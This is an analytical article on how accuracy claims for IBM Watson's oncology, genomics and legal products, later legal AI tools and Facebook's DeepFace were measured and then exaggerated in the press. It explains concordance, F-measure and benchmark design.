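Writers began to change the wording almost at once. The headline of a 2003 California Healthline news summary, *About 55% of U.S. Patients Receive Recommended Care, Rand Study Finds*, makes the figure a share of patients, while the text describes physicians following best practice "about 55% of the time". RAND's own summary, *The First National Report Card on Quality of Health Care in America* (2006), rounds the figure and reports that adults receive "about half of recommended care". A 2013 IBM slide gives it as "55% medicine evidence based" and cites no source.

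Nussbaum's own wording varied too. In a speech in Raleigh in February 2013, the month of the Watson launch, he spoke of "coin-toss medicine". According to MedCity News' *How do private insurers set reimbursement rates* (2013), he was referring to a RAND finding that patients with asthma and other obstructive lung diseases get only half the proper care. Fierce Healthcare's *WellPoint CMO touts evidence-based reimbursement decisions* covered the same speech and applied the phrase to insurers' decisions about what to pay for.

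In June he told an IBM conference that patients get the right treatment 55% of the time, and again compared this to flipping a coin. SiliconANGLE reported the remark that way on 22 June, but its first summary of the talk, on 13 June, reported him as saying that "nearly half of prescribed procedures are ineffective". In the RAND study, the other 45% was care that patients should have received but didn't, whereas the summary describes care that they received and that failed.

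The 50% in the Forbes article therefore probably comes from the RAND study. Nussbaum had cited the study in writing and described its result as a coin toss in the same month. In the student's summary, the 50% applies to health professionals' decisions in general, which also fits a study of general care better than one of lung cancer. But this is an inference, because no surviving report of the press event gives Nussbaum's source. WellPoint had data on millions of patients and could have made its own estimate for lung cancer. "Lung diseases" may also have become "lung cancer" somewhere between Nussbaum's notes and the printed article, though there is no direct evidence for this.

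If the inference is correct, the comparison had no human baseline, because doctors and Watson were never measured on the same task. The 50% would be a rounded measure, based on RAND's indicators, of how much recommended care about 7,000 American adults received around the year 2000, for everything from screening to chronic disease. The 90% would be Watson's score on requests for insurance approval about a decade later. A single figure also leaves out large differences within American medicine. In the same testimony, Nussbaum reported that children received 68% of recommended care for acute problems but only 41% of recommended preventive care.

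### "Four times more accurate" than nurses

In Gollub's list, Watson helps nurses diagnose cancer and is four times more accurate than they are. The nurses may come from WellPoint's pilot, where nurses worked with Watson every day, but they reviewed treatment requests and didn't diagnose cancer. A writer who merged the insurance project with the cancer project, as Forbes seems to have done, could easily have concluded that nurses used Watson for diagnosis.

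The 90% figure is harder to explain. A claim also circulated that 90% of the nurses who used Watson followed its guidance. That would measure how often people accept the system's advice, which they may do because it is right, because it usually matches what they already think, or because they are busy. It doesn't measure how accurate the nurses would have been without Watson, so it can't be used to compare their accuracy with Watson's.

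The older percentages don't make Watson four times as accurate either. At 90% against 50%, Watson would be right 1.8 times as often as the humans and wrong one-fifth as often. With Nussbaum's 55% in place of 50%, it would be right about 1.6 times as often, and the humans would make 4.5 times as many mistakes. Somebody could have rounded 4.5 down to four and then confused fewer mistakes with greater accuracy, but nothing in the reports from 2012 and 2013 supports either guess, so the origin of "four times" remains unknown.

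## Watson and tumour boards: agreement reported as accuracy

No test has come to light to support the 2013 claim about Watson and lung cancer, but a few years later IBM had studies to cite for a product it was selling, Watson for Oncology. Hospitals in India, Thailand and South Korea had compared its advice with their own specialists' decisions. They measured concordance, which is how often a system's recommendation agrees with that of chosen experts. Some concordance rates were above 90%, and news reports often made them sound like measures of how good the advice was.

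A doctor or nurse enters a patient's details, and Watson for Oncology sorts the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Researchers usually compare its advice with that of a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to discuss difficult cases. In most of these studies, researchers counted it as agreement if Watson had listed the board's treatment as either "recommended" or "for consideration".

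Watson's concordance, the rate at which it agrees with a tumour board, would measure accuracy only if the board's choice were always correct and every other choice were wrong. If two drugs would suit a patient equally well, and the board picks one while Watson offers only the other, the case counts against Watson although nobody made a mistake. If both pick a drug that is out of date, the case counts in Watson's favour. Because Watson was trained to follow the preferences of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, its concordance elsewhere depends partly on whether the local doctors share those preferences.

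The ideal agreement score is unclear. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* points out that adding AI would have little value if it agreed with the doctors every time.

### From 46% to 93% on the same patients

The best-known study comes from the Manipal hospital in Bangalore, which had recently adopted Watson. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) ran Watson in 2016 on 638 breast cancer cases that the hospital's tumour board had decided between 2014 and 2016. Watson's recommendations matched the board's original decisions in 73% of cases. The board then reviewed the cases where they differed, and concordance rose to 90% in the results the team presented in December 2016 and to 93% in the published paper.

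The second look was justified because drugs and guidelines had changed, and board members meeting in 2014 could not have had all the information available to Watson in 2016. In IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, the company's deputy chief health officer wrote that the rise from 73% to 90% showed Watson was up to date with the science.

In *Journal Review*, a critique of the paper, Coiera (2018) objects that the board reconsidered only the disagreements, so the second look could raise concordance but not lower it. Suppose medicine had not changed, and the board had a 73% chance of choosing one of Watson's acceptable treatments each time it saw a case. A second look at the other 27% of cases would add 73% of 27%, or about 20 percentage points, for a total of 93%. A second look at every case would leave concordance at 73%. This example exaggerates the role of chance, because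 doctors don't choose treatments at random, but the rise alone can't show that Watson had kept up with changes in medicine.

The rise also means that the board changed its earlier decision for roughly 130 of the 638 patients. It may have had excellent reasons, but a panel that changes its answer for one patient in five is a poor standard for measuring accuracy.

Coiera also found in the paper that the board's treatment was among those Watson "recommended" in only 46% of cases in the first comparison. The rest of the 73% came from the "for consideration" group. He could not tell how many treatments Watson usually put in that group, so he could not judge how easy it was to get a match.

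| What counts as agreement | Which decision of the board | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| "recommended" only | original | 46% |
| "recommended" or "for consideration" | original | 73% |
| "recommended" or "for consideration" | after the second look, 2016 report | 90% |
| "recommended" or "for consideration" | after the second look, 2018 paper | 93% |

The test also excluded several rarer types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on. Two trainee oncologists read the records and entered the data by hand, so Watson worked from information that people had already found and interpreted. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it.

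The press dropped most of these conditions. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reported that Watson "made the same recommendations as doctors 90% of the time". It then gave figures of 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so the overall figure must lie between 45% and 80%. The breakdown evidently came from the first comparison and the 90% from the second. The cancer education charity ecancer changed the denominator from cases to recommendations, writing that 90% of Watson's acceptable recommendations matched the board's. If Watson lists five treatments and the board picks one of them, the case counts as agreement, but four of the five recommendations don't match.

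Healthcare IT News was more careful in the text of *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds*, which gave the 73% and linked the breakdown to it, but the headline added the word "accurately". Researchers have also blurred the distinction between agreement and accuracy. A 2023 review, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, lists concordance rates in its results table.

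### The same product in Bangalore, Bangkok and Incheon

In June 2017 three hospitals presented results at the annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* said that Watson agreed with expert doctors around the world "in the vast majority of cases". The case numbers below come from Business Insider and, for the hospital in Incheon, from Shin, Lee and colleagues' *Use of a cognitive computing system* (2017).

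| Hospital | Cancer | Cases | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, Bangalore | lung | 112 | 96% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | rectal | 124 | 93% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | colon | 126 | 81% |
| Bumrungrad, Bangkok | several types | not given | 83% |
| Gil Medical Centre, Incheon | colon | 340 | 73% |
| Gil Medical Centre, Incheon | stomach | 185 | 49% |

Ricci's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors*, published on the trade site pharmaphorum, opened with agreement "up to 96% of the time". This figure is correct, but it is the highest of six results and comes from the smallest group whose size is known. The 95% Wilson interval for those 112 cases is 91% to 99%. Pooling the five groups of known size gives about 75%, which is still a majority but well below 96%. Ricci also gave the stomach cancer figure as 43%, but the hospital's abstract reports 90 matches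 in 185 cases, or 49%, so the 43% is probably a mistake. He did warn readers that the studies didn't show Watson could improve doctors' decisions.

The low score for stomach cancer shows most clearly why concordance isn't accuracy. Shin and colleagues explain that Korean national insurance did not cover one drug combination, and that Korean doctors routinely used another that American doctors did not. A doctor in Incheon following local practice and Watson following New York practice could recommend different treatments and both be sound. Concordance also varied with the severity of the disease. Among the colon cancer patients, it was 85% for those having treatment after surgery and 40% for those whose cancer had spread.

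A later study at the same hospital, *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018), used a stricter rule that counted only Watson's preferred option as agreement. Of 656 colon cancer patients, 48.9% had received that option. Counting Watson's alternatives as well raised concordance to 65.8%. For patients aged 70 and over, concordance was only 20.2%. Age and insurance cover were among the main reasons for disagreement.

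Other hospitals reported even wider differences. The health news site STAT investigated the product in a September 2017 article, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Oncologists at a Danish hospital told STAT that they had agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and had dropped the project. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The Mongolian patients may well have received better care as a result, but the agreement there can't be evidence that Watson's advice was right, because it came from generalists following that advice.

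Hospitals could also add their own treatments to the system, which would raise their concordance with it. The manager of the Watson programme in Bangkok told STAT that his doctors saw little point in doing so, because Watson would only return the treatments they had just added.

### A panel judges both answers

IBM later paid for a study in Bangkok that assessed quality separately from agreement. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) compared a treatment Watson recommended with the one the patient's doctor had chosen. Where the two differed, a panel of experienced oncologists judged both without knowing which was Watson's.

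The treatments were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs. In the other 147, the panel accepted Watson's treatment in 72 and the doctor's in 100. In 19 pairs, it accepted Watson's and rejected the doctor's. A concordance study using the same strict match would have counted all 147 as failures, including the 72 in which the panel accepted Watson's treatment.

If all the identical treatments were acceptable too, Watson's advice was acceptable in 76% of pairs and the doctors' in 85%. Unlike the 2013 claim, this comparison has a human baseline from the same patients. It probably favours the doctors somewhat, because the panel came from their hospital and defined an acceptable treatment as one that followed the hospital's practices. The panel did not review the identical pairs, so it could not catch mistakes that Watson and the doctors had both made.

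Suwanvecho and colleagues would rather compare doctors working with and without Watson, and then follow their patients. They cite one study that did part of this. A tumour board that used Watson for high-risk breast cancer changed its decision in 5% of cases, and the share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%.

### "99% the same" and "30% more" in North Carolina

A second pair of figures came from a different product, Watson for Genomics. It takes a list of the mutations in a patient's tumour and picks out the "actionable" ones, which may respond to an approved drug or one in a clinical trial. At the University of North Carolina (UNC), a board of experts did the same job by hand, and in 2015 researchers ran 1,018 of its past cases through Watson.

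The results were on television more than a year before they appeared in a journal. A crew from the CBS programme *60 Minutes* visited in March 2016, according to UNC Lineberger, the university's cancer centre, and the report aired on 9 October. The researchers submitted their paper in April 2017. *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*, by Patel, Michelini and colleagues, appeared online that November and in print in 2018.

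Norman Sharpless, who headed the centre, wrote in IBM's *As Seen On 60 Minutes* that Watson had found the same potential therapies as the board 99% of the time. He added that in nearly 300 patients it had found useful information that the board had missed. In CBS News' *A.I. making a difference in cancer care*, a preview of the programme, he described these patients as people for whom "Watson identified a treatment". By the next summer, IBM (2017) was reporting "300 additional therapies" instead of nearly 300 patients.

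| Version | Agreement with the board | What Watson added |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpless on IBM's blog, 2016 | same potential therapies, 99% | information for nearly 300 patients |
| CBS News, 2016 | same treatments, 99% | a treatment for 30% of patients |
| IBM, June 2017 | not mentioned | 300 therapies |
| Patel and colleagues | all the board's actionable mutations | actionable mutations in 323 patients (32%) |

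The 99% does not appear in the paper, which reports that Watson flagged every mutation the board had considered actionable. The earlier figure may have come from a preliminary analysis, or from counting therapies instead of mutations. The 30% is close to the paper's figure of 323 out of 1,018 patients, or 32%. But the additional findings all involved eight genes that were missing from the board's list, and the paper lists about six kinds of treatment for them, far fewer than 300.

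Patel and colleagues argue that adding the eight genes to the board's list would not have kept it up to date, because new papers and trials keep changing what belongs on it. For nearly a quarter of the 323 patients, the new finding depended on a trial that had opened within a month before Watson's analysis. This supports their argument for a system that keeps checking. It also makes the comparison seem less like a test of skill, because a board that met in 2012 could not have recommended a trial that opened in 2015.

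Finding an option for a patient also does not guarantee that it will help. Of the 323 patients, 98 had died by the time of the analysis, 145 had no sign of disease, 29 had lost contact with the researchers and 4 had withdrawn. That left 47 whose treatment might change, or 4.6% of all the patients studied. The researchers reported the findings to those patients' doctors but knew of no patient who had entered a trial as a result.

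The number is low partly because the study used old cases. Watson might have found usable options for more people if it had analysed their tumours at the time. Even then, the treatments might not have worked. *Cognitive Computing to Guide Molecular-Based Therapy Selection* (Ellisen, 2018), a commentary published with the paper, describes SHIVA, a randomised trial in which doctors matched drugs to tumour mutations. The matched drugs did not keep the disease from getting worse for any longer than treatments doctors had chosen in the usual way. In another trial, MOSCATO, patients did better on matched drugs than they had on their previous treatment, though that is a weaker comparison. Sharpless himself had written on IBM's blog that this kind of medicine would affect outcomes for perhaps fewer than 10% of patients.

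Some coverage of the paper was careful. Chief Healthcare Executive reported the 47 patients and explained that most of the others had died or no longer had active cancer. But after the paper came out, Selanikio repeated the older figures of 99% and 300 patients in *The Shaming of Watson*, an essay defending the product.

### The STAT investigations and what became of Watson for Oncology

STAT reported in 2017 that Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the system how to treat particular kinds of patient. Watson did not learn from whether patients lived or died. IBM's marketing emphasised the millions of articles that Watson could search, but Watson searched them to find support for a recommendation it had already made.

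Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this a "very unapologetic bias" and defended it as based on vast experience. He has a point, since a patient far from any specialist might gain a lot from the preferences of New York doctors. But IBM's customers did not always know whose preferences they were getting, and the head of a New Jersey hospital group told STAT the information was "global". The head of Watson Health said the sheer amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later explained that she had meant Watson in general.

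STAT also reported that no independent study had tested whether the system worked. All but one of the existing studies came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. IBM replied that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the system before its release, that the company had presented data at conferences and in peer-reviewed journals, and that hospitals could adapt the system to local practice.

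Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* summarises extracts from internal IBM presentations that STAT published in July 2018. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using a small number of invented cases. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, despite a warning against giving the drug to patients with serious bleeding. IBM had also designed studies to produce favourable results, according to the slides.

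Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations had come up during system testing and had not gone to real patients. It defended the invented cases by saying that old records don't reflect the newest standards of care. IBM said it had improved the product through 11 software releases in the previous year. Neither reply shows how often the released version gave unsafe advice, and a few examples from internal slides can't show that either.

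The MD Anderson cancer centre in Houston had been building a separate adviser with Watson but ended the project in early 2017, after spending more than $60 million. Selanikio notes that the auditors criticised the contracts, not the technology, and that they quoted staff as saying an internal lung cancer test had reached "an accuracy of prediction near 90 percent". It is unclear from the passage he quotes what Watson was predicting.

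By IBM's count, the number of hospitals with agreements to use Watson for Oncology continued to grow, from more than 50 in 2017 to 230 a year later. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

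## Legal claims: from "90% against 70%" to "AI beats lawyers"

The cancer claims about Watson can be traced to a press event and a named speaker, but the legal claim in Gollub's list cannot. It says that Watson gives legal advice with 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for humans. Copies such as *The Future Is Here* include the condition "so far for more or less basic stuff". Nobody seems to have published a test that produced either figure. Web searches for the wording of the claim, IBM's statements about law, the start-up ROSS Intelligence and the law firm BakerHostetler found announcements, news stories and more copies of the list, but no measurement. The searches were few, and a speaker in Berlin may have had figures that never reached the web. IBM and its partners made much more modest claims in public.

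### What IBM and ROSS Intelligence claimed

Around the time of Watson's *Jeopardy!* match in 2011, IBM's general counsel, Robert Weber, wrote that the technology "could become a real boon to the legal profession", according to the ABA Journal's *Watson Computer, Making 'Jeopardy' Debut, Could Do Associate Research, IBM GC Says*. *Cognitive Computing Will Transform Professions*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, predicts that young lawyers "will be able to" ask Watson questions in plain language and get suggested answers ranked by confidence. A confidence level is the system's own estimate, though it can look like an accuracy rate. Somebody has to check the answers to find out whether those given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

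In May 2015 IBM's chief executive mentioned ROSS as a partner in a conference speech. A legal technology blogger from Prism Legal attended, found few legal applications on show and reported no accuracy figures. Kira Systems, a competitor that made software for reading contracts, complained in *One ring to rule them all?* that it had not seen published accuracy numbers for contract systems built on Watson.

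ROSS, a legal research tool built on Watson, is the best candidate for the product behind the claim. On 5 May 2016 ROSS Intelligence (2016) announced that BakerHostetler, a US firm with more than 940 lawyers, would license it for its bankruptcy team. In the announcement, the company promised "highly relevant, evidence-based candidate answers" and a program that improves as lawyers use it, but gave no accuracy figure for ROSS or for lawyers. The task was also narrower than the one in the list. ROSS found material on bankruptcy law for lawyers, who then advised their clients, whereas Gollub told readers they could get legal advice themselves within seconds.

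ROSS's co-founder first made the deal public at a Watson conference at Vanderbilt Law School in April, the month of the Berlin summit, so a speaker in Berlin could easily have had ROSS in mind. That would explain why Watson and lawyers are in the list, but not where the percentages came from.

The press exaggerated the deal in other ways. A week after the announcement, Addady (2016) wrote in the Fortune article *Meet Ross, the World's First Robot Lawyer* that ROSS "just got a job", describing a software licence as a hiring. Even this article gives no percentages. CBS News' *First there was Jeopardy-winning Watson -- now there's ROSS* mentions a lengthy testing period at several law firms, so the company may have had unpublished results.

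A 90% figure did circulate among lawyers, because the legal news site JD Journal repeated the claim that around 90% of nurses follow Watson's advice. Somebody may have applied that number to lawyers, but this is a guess, and there is no similar possible source for the 70%.

### Twenty lawyers and five short contracts

Two years later, LawGeex, an Israeli company that sells contract review software, published the results of an actual test. It had 20 US-trained lawyers and its own program look for risks in five non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), LawGeex put the program's accuracy at 94% and the lawyers' average at 85%. The best lawyer also scored 94%, and the worst scored 67%. The program took 26 seconds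 and the lawyers an average of 92 minutes.

Law professors from Duke, Stanford and other universities advised on LawGeex's study, and Christopher Ray, a lawyer the company calls independent, administered it. According to Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*, academics chose the issues that a reader should expect in a standard NDA, and senior academic lawyers wrote the model answers. Ray picked the five contracts from a public collection of documents from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They total 18 pages, according to the study as quoted in Best Practice AI's *The LawGeex AI algorithm outperforms human lawyers by 9% in identifying issues*. The program had not seen these contracts before, but it had trained on tens of thousands of other NDAs.

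The "accuracy" in the results is not the share of all decisions that were right. Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018) reproduces the method. Ray counted the issues that each participant found, missed or wrongly reported. From these he calculated recall (the share of real issues found) and precision (the share of reports that were correct), which doctors call sensitivity and positive predictive value. The final score is their harmonic mean, known as the F-measure:

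F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Very different reviewers can get the same F-measure. Here are three invented ones, working on contracts with 100 issues:

| Reviewer | Issues found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 6 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| B | 89 | 0 | 89% | 100% | 94% |
| C | 100 | 13 | 100% | 88% | 94% |

A company that fears hidden obligations would much rather hire C, who wastes some of its time, than B, who misses 11 issues. The press release gives only the combined score, so readers can't tell whether the program was more like B or C. Prism Legal's *AI Beats Lawyers in NDA Review Accuracy* points out that the F-measure is a standard choice for such comparisons. It also has the advantage of giving no credit for the many clauses that contain nothing to report, but calling it "accuracy" is misleading.

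The 153 paragraphs came from only five contracts, and paragraphs from one contract, like several scans of one patient, are not independent. A single contract could also change the average considerably. The program scored 100% on one of them, and if Ray had instead picked an NDA on which it scored 70%, its average would have fallen from 94% to 88%. The lawyers might have done worse on that NDA too, but five contracts are too few to establish how large the gap is in general.

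The test also can't show how the program would do on other kinds of contract. In *Automated Review of Contracts*, published on Adams Drafting, the contract drafting authority Ken Adams accepted the results but called NDAs the "cockroach of the contract world" because they are everywhere and keep raising the same issues. Adams now heads a division of LegalSifter, which also makes contract review software. He thought the issues in the test were very broad. Noticing that a contract restricts the hiring of the other side's staff, for example, is only the start of deciding whether the restriction is acceptable. He also objected that a well-run company would give its reviewers a checklist, while these lawyers had to rely on experience. That may be too harsh, since Artificial Lawyer reports that they worked from a set of clause definitions. Even so, the program had probably had far more practice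 with such categories than the lawyers.

Opinions differ on whether the test conditions favored the lawyers. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the study, thought the test might understate the benefit of AI because the lawyers were fully focused and not rushing to finish before a flight. But even the slowest lawyer stopped 84 minutes before the four-hour limit. The lawyers may have been sure of their answers or had little reason to recheck them.

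### How a tie became a defeat

LawGeex itself widened the claim. It opened its press release by announcing that AI had overtaken lawyers in spotting risks in "everyday business contracts", but it had tested only one type, NDAs. A later post on its blog is titled *20 Top Lawyers Beaten by Legal AI*, although by the company's own figures one of the 20 tied with the AI. The post quotes nine of them, including a contracts administrator and two former practising lawyers who had founded companies. They may all have been very good at reading NDAs, but the description "top" comes from LawGeex.

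The World Economic Forum published *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* later in 2018. The article correctly reports the tie a few lines below the headline, which most people would take to mean that the program beat all 20. It also describes the lawyers as coming "from global firms such as Goldman Sachs", but LawGeex had written only that some had experience there.

The podcast site World Transformed reported that the program scored 95%. It was discussing an article dated 25 February 2018, the day before the press release, so the number may come from an early copy of the results. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the lawyers' score for the program's, because Legal Futures reports that the two best lawyers scored 95%, one point above the program. The two accounts of the best lawyer's score conflict, but neither shows that the program beat every lawyer.

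Best Practice AI's "by 9%" is another small error, because the gap is nine percentage points and 94 is about 11% more than 85. The Law Gazette had the best short version. It attributed the scores to LawGeex and said that they took account of false positives and negatives.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Language models then changed what lawyers feared from AI. In 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The two companies that dominate US legal research began to sell tools that they said would prevent such inventions, which are one kind of "hallucination". LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly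 zero". Both companies' tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question.

Neither company published evidence for these promises, according to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). The team, based mainly at Stanford, compiled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that it could not choose questions by their results. It copied 40 of them word for word from an existing legal benchmark and a set of bar exam practice questions, and wrote or adapted the rest. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a mistake, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for somebody's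 solar panels is guilty of theft.

Lawyers on the team then graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, incomplete if the tool declined to answer or left out its sources, and accurate if it was correct and properly sourced. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
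|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same headline hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI reached it largely by not giving complete answers. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error. With 202 questions, the 95% Wilson intervals are roughly 13% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The grading adds some uncertainty, since another grader who relabelled 48 of the answers agreed with the original labels 85% of the time. All three tools hallucinated less than OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without a database.

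Whether the vendors' promises were false depends on what "hallucination" means. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that a different judge had decided. The citation had a working link and was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the case was not invented. Magesh and colleagues accept that LexisNexis's claim could be true in that sense, but they think such errors are more dangerous than invented cases because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them. Thomson Reuters executives had used the word both for invented cases and laws and for any plausible but false answer.

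Thomson Reuters had not made its main Westlaw tool available for research, so the first version of the study tested only Ask Practical Law AI. The company issued a statement about the paper on 24 May 2024 (infoDOCKET, *AI on Trial*, 2024) and gave the team access to the Westlaw tool. The new results were worse for the company, as LawNext reported in *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

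This study's figures have also changed in retelling. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the university's own summary, gives Westlaw's rate as more than 34%, one point above the figure in the published paper. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues found "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses", which wrongly describes every false statement and misread source as an invented case. A marketing page, *Best AI Tools for Legal Research in 2026* (2026), attributes the 17% to Lexis+ with Protégé, but LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, after the test. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes this timing and advises readers to treat the study with caution. The newer tools may be much better, but the 2024 figures don't cover them.

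### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

By 2025 there was better evidence for the claim that AI could outperform lawyers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Practising lawyers had two weeks to answer the same questions, using any tools except generative AI, and the graders did not know who had written which answer. The AI products were 78% to 81% accurate. The lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

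That is almost the 70% in Gollub's list, but it doesn't support the old claim, because Vals AI tested different systems nine years later. The result does suggest that AI products of mid-2025 could match or beat lawyers at answering self-contained research questions. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten question types and gave fewer answers that scored zero. Vals AI also suspects that the lawyers' shorter answers lost marks for leaving out elements on the graders' list.

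Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, so the table includes only companies that agreed to have their scores published. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer. Some of its averages are also inconsistent. It reports that AI did better on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where lawyers did better, their average lead was 9 points. Those figures imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the overall scores are only 5 to 9 points apart.

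The press mostly dropped the conditions. In *AI outperforms lawyers in legal research, new study reveals*, Robbie (2025) wrote that lawyers "consistently fell short". LawNext was more careful but gave the number of questions as 210 and identified ChatGPT as GPT-4, which Vals AI's report does not. A consultant working with Vals AI told Artificial Lawyer (*Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, 2025) that the test had left out research for court filings, where public chatbots had caused the big problems.

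The gap between the best AI tool and the best lawyer was even narrower in a contract-drafting test from September 2025. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced reliable drafts 73.3% of the time, the best lawyer 70% and the lawyers overall 56.7%. The test had 30 tasks. If Gemini and the best lawyer each did all of them, Gemini produced 22 reliable drafts and the lawyer 21.

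AI models still invent citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version from mid-2024. AI can help catch these errors, but it raises many false alarms. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, reached 84.4% recall but an F-measure of only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, its precision was about 41%, so roughly three in five of its warnings were wrong. A company could truthfully advertise that this checker "catches 84% of errors" without mentioning the false alarms.

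According to Hicks, by November 2026 a public database listed more than 2,000 court decisions involving material made up by AI, mostly in cases where people represented themselves. The problem is common enough to occupy courts around the world, but the total can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI.

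## Face recognition "better than humans"

Gollub's list also claims that Facebook has software that recognises faces better than people do. Unlike the legal percentages, this claim has a likely source. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a system built at Facebook that scored 97.35% on a benchmark called Labeled Faces in the Wild. The paper's results table lists the human score on the same benchmark as 97.53%, slightly higher than the system's.

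Taigman and colleagues claimed only that they were "closely approaching human-level performance". The paper's subtitle begins "Closing the Gap", which a hasty reader could take to mean that the gap had closed. The list doesn't mention the paper, so the connection is an inference. By 2016 other developers' systems had passed the human score, and the writer may have credited Facebook with one of their results.

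### 6,000 pairs of photographs

Labeled Faces in the Wild is a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, most of them public figures in the news. In the main test, a system classifies 6,000 pairs of these photographs as showing either the same person or two different people. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing would score about 50%.

DeepFace first finds points such as the eyes and mouth and uses a generic 3D model of a head to turn the face towards the viewer. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, and the system compares the lists for the two photographs. Facebook trained the network on 4.4 million of its users' photographs, showing about 4,000 people. Several such networks combined scored 97.35%. A single network scored 95.92% without any training on the benchmark's pairs and 97.00% with some.

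The gap between DeepFace and people was 0.18 percentage points, or about 11 pairs out of 6,000. That is less than the system's standard error of 0.25 points. "About as good as people on this test" would have been a fair summary in 2014.

### Ten online workers for each pair

The human score comes from a 2009 study by Kumar and three colleagues at Columbia University, who showed the pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Ten workers judged each pair and rated their confidence, and the team averaged their replies.

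With the original photographs, people scored 99.20%. When the team blacked out everything except the face, the score fell to 97.53%. When it hid the face instead, people still scored 94.27% from the hair, clothes and background, partly because some subjects had been photographed more than once against the same background. Taigman and colleagues used the score for cropped faces, which is a reasonable comparison for software that analyzes only the face. But a person checking a photograph normally sees all of it, and a claim about "humans" omits the fact that these people saw only cropped faces.

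The averaging may also have raised the human score. If the team combined the ten ratings before scoring them, 97.53% is the score of a panel of ten, and a panel usually does better than its members alone.

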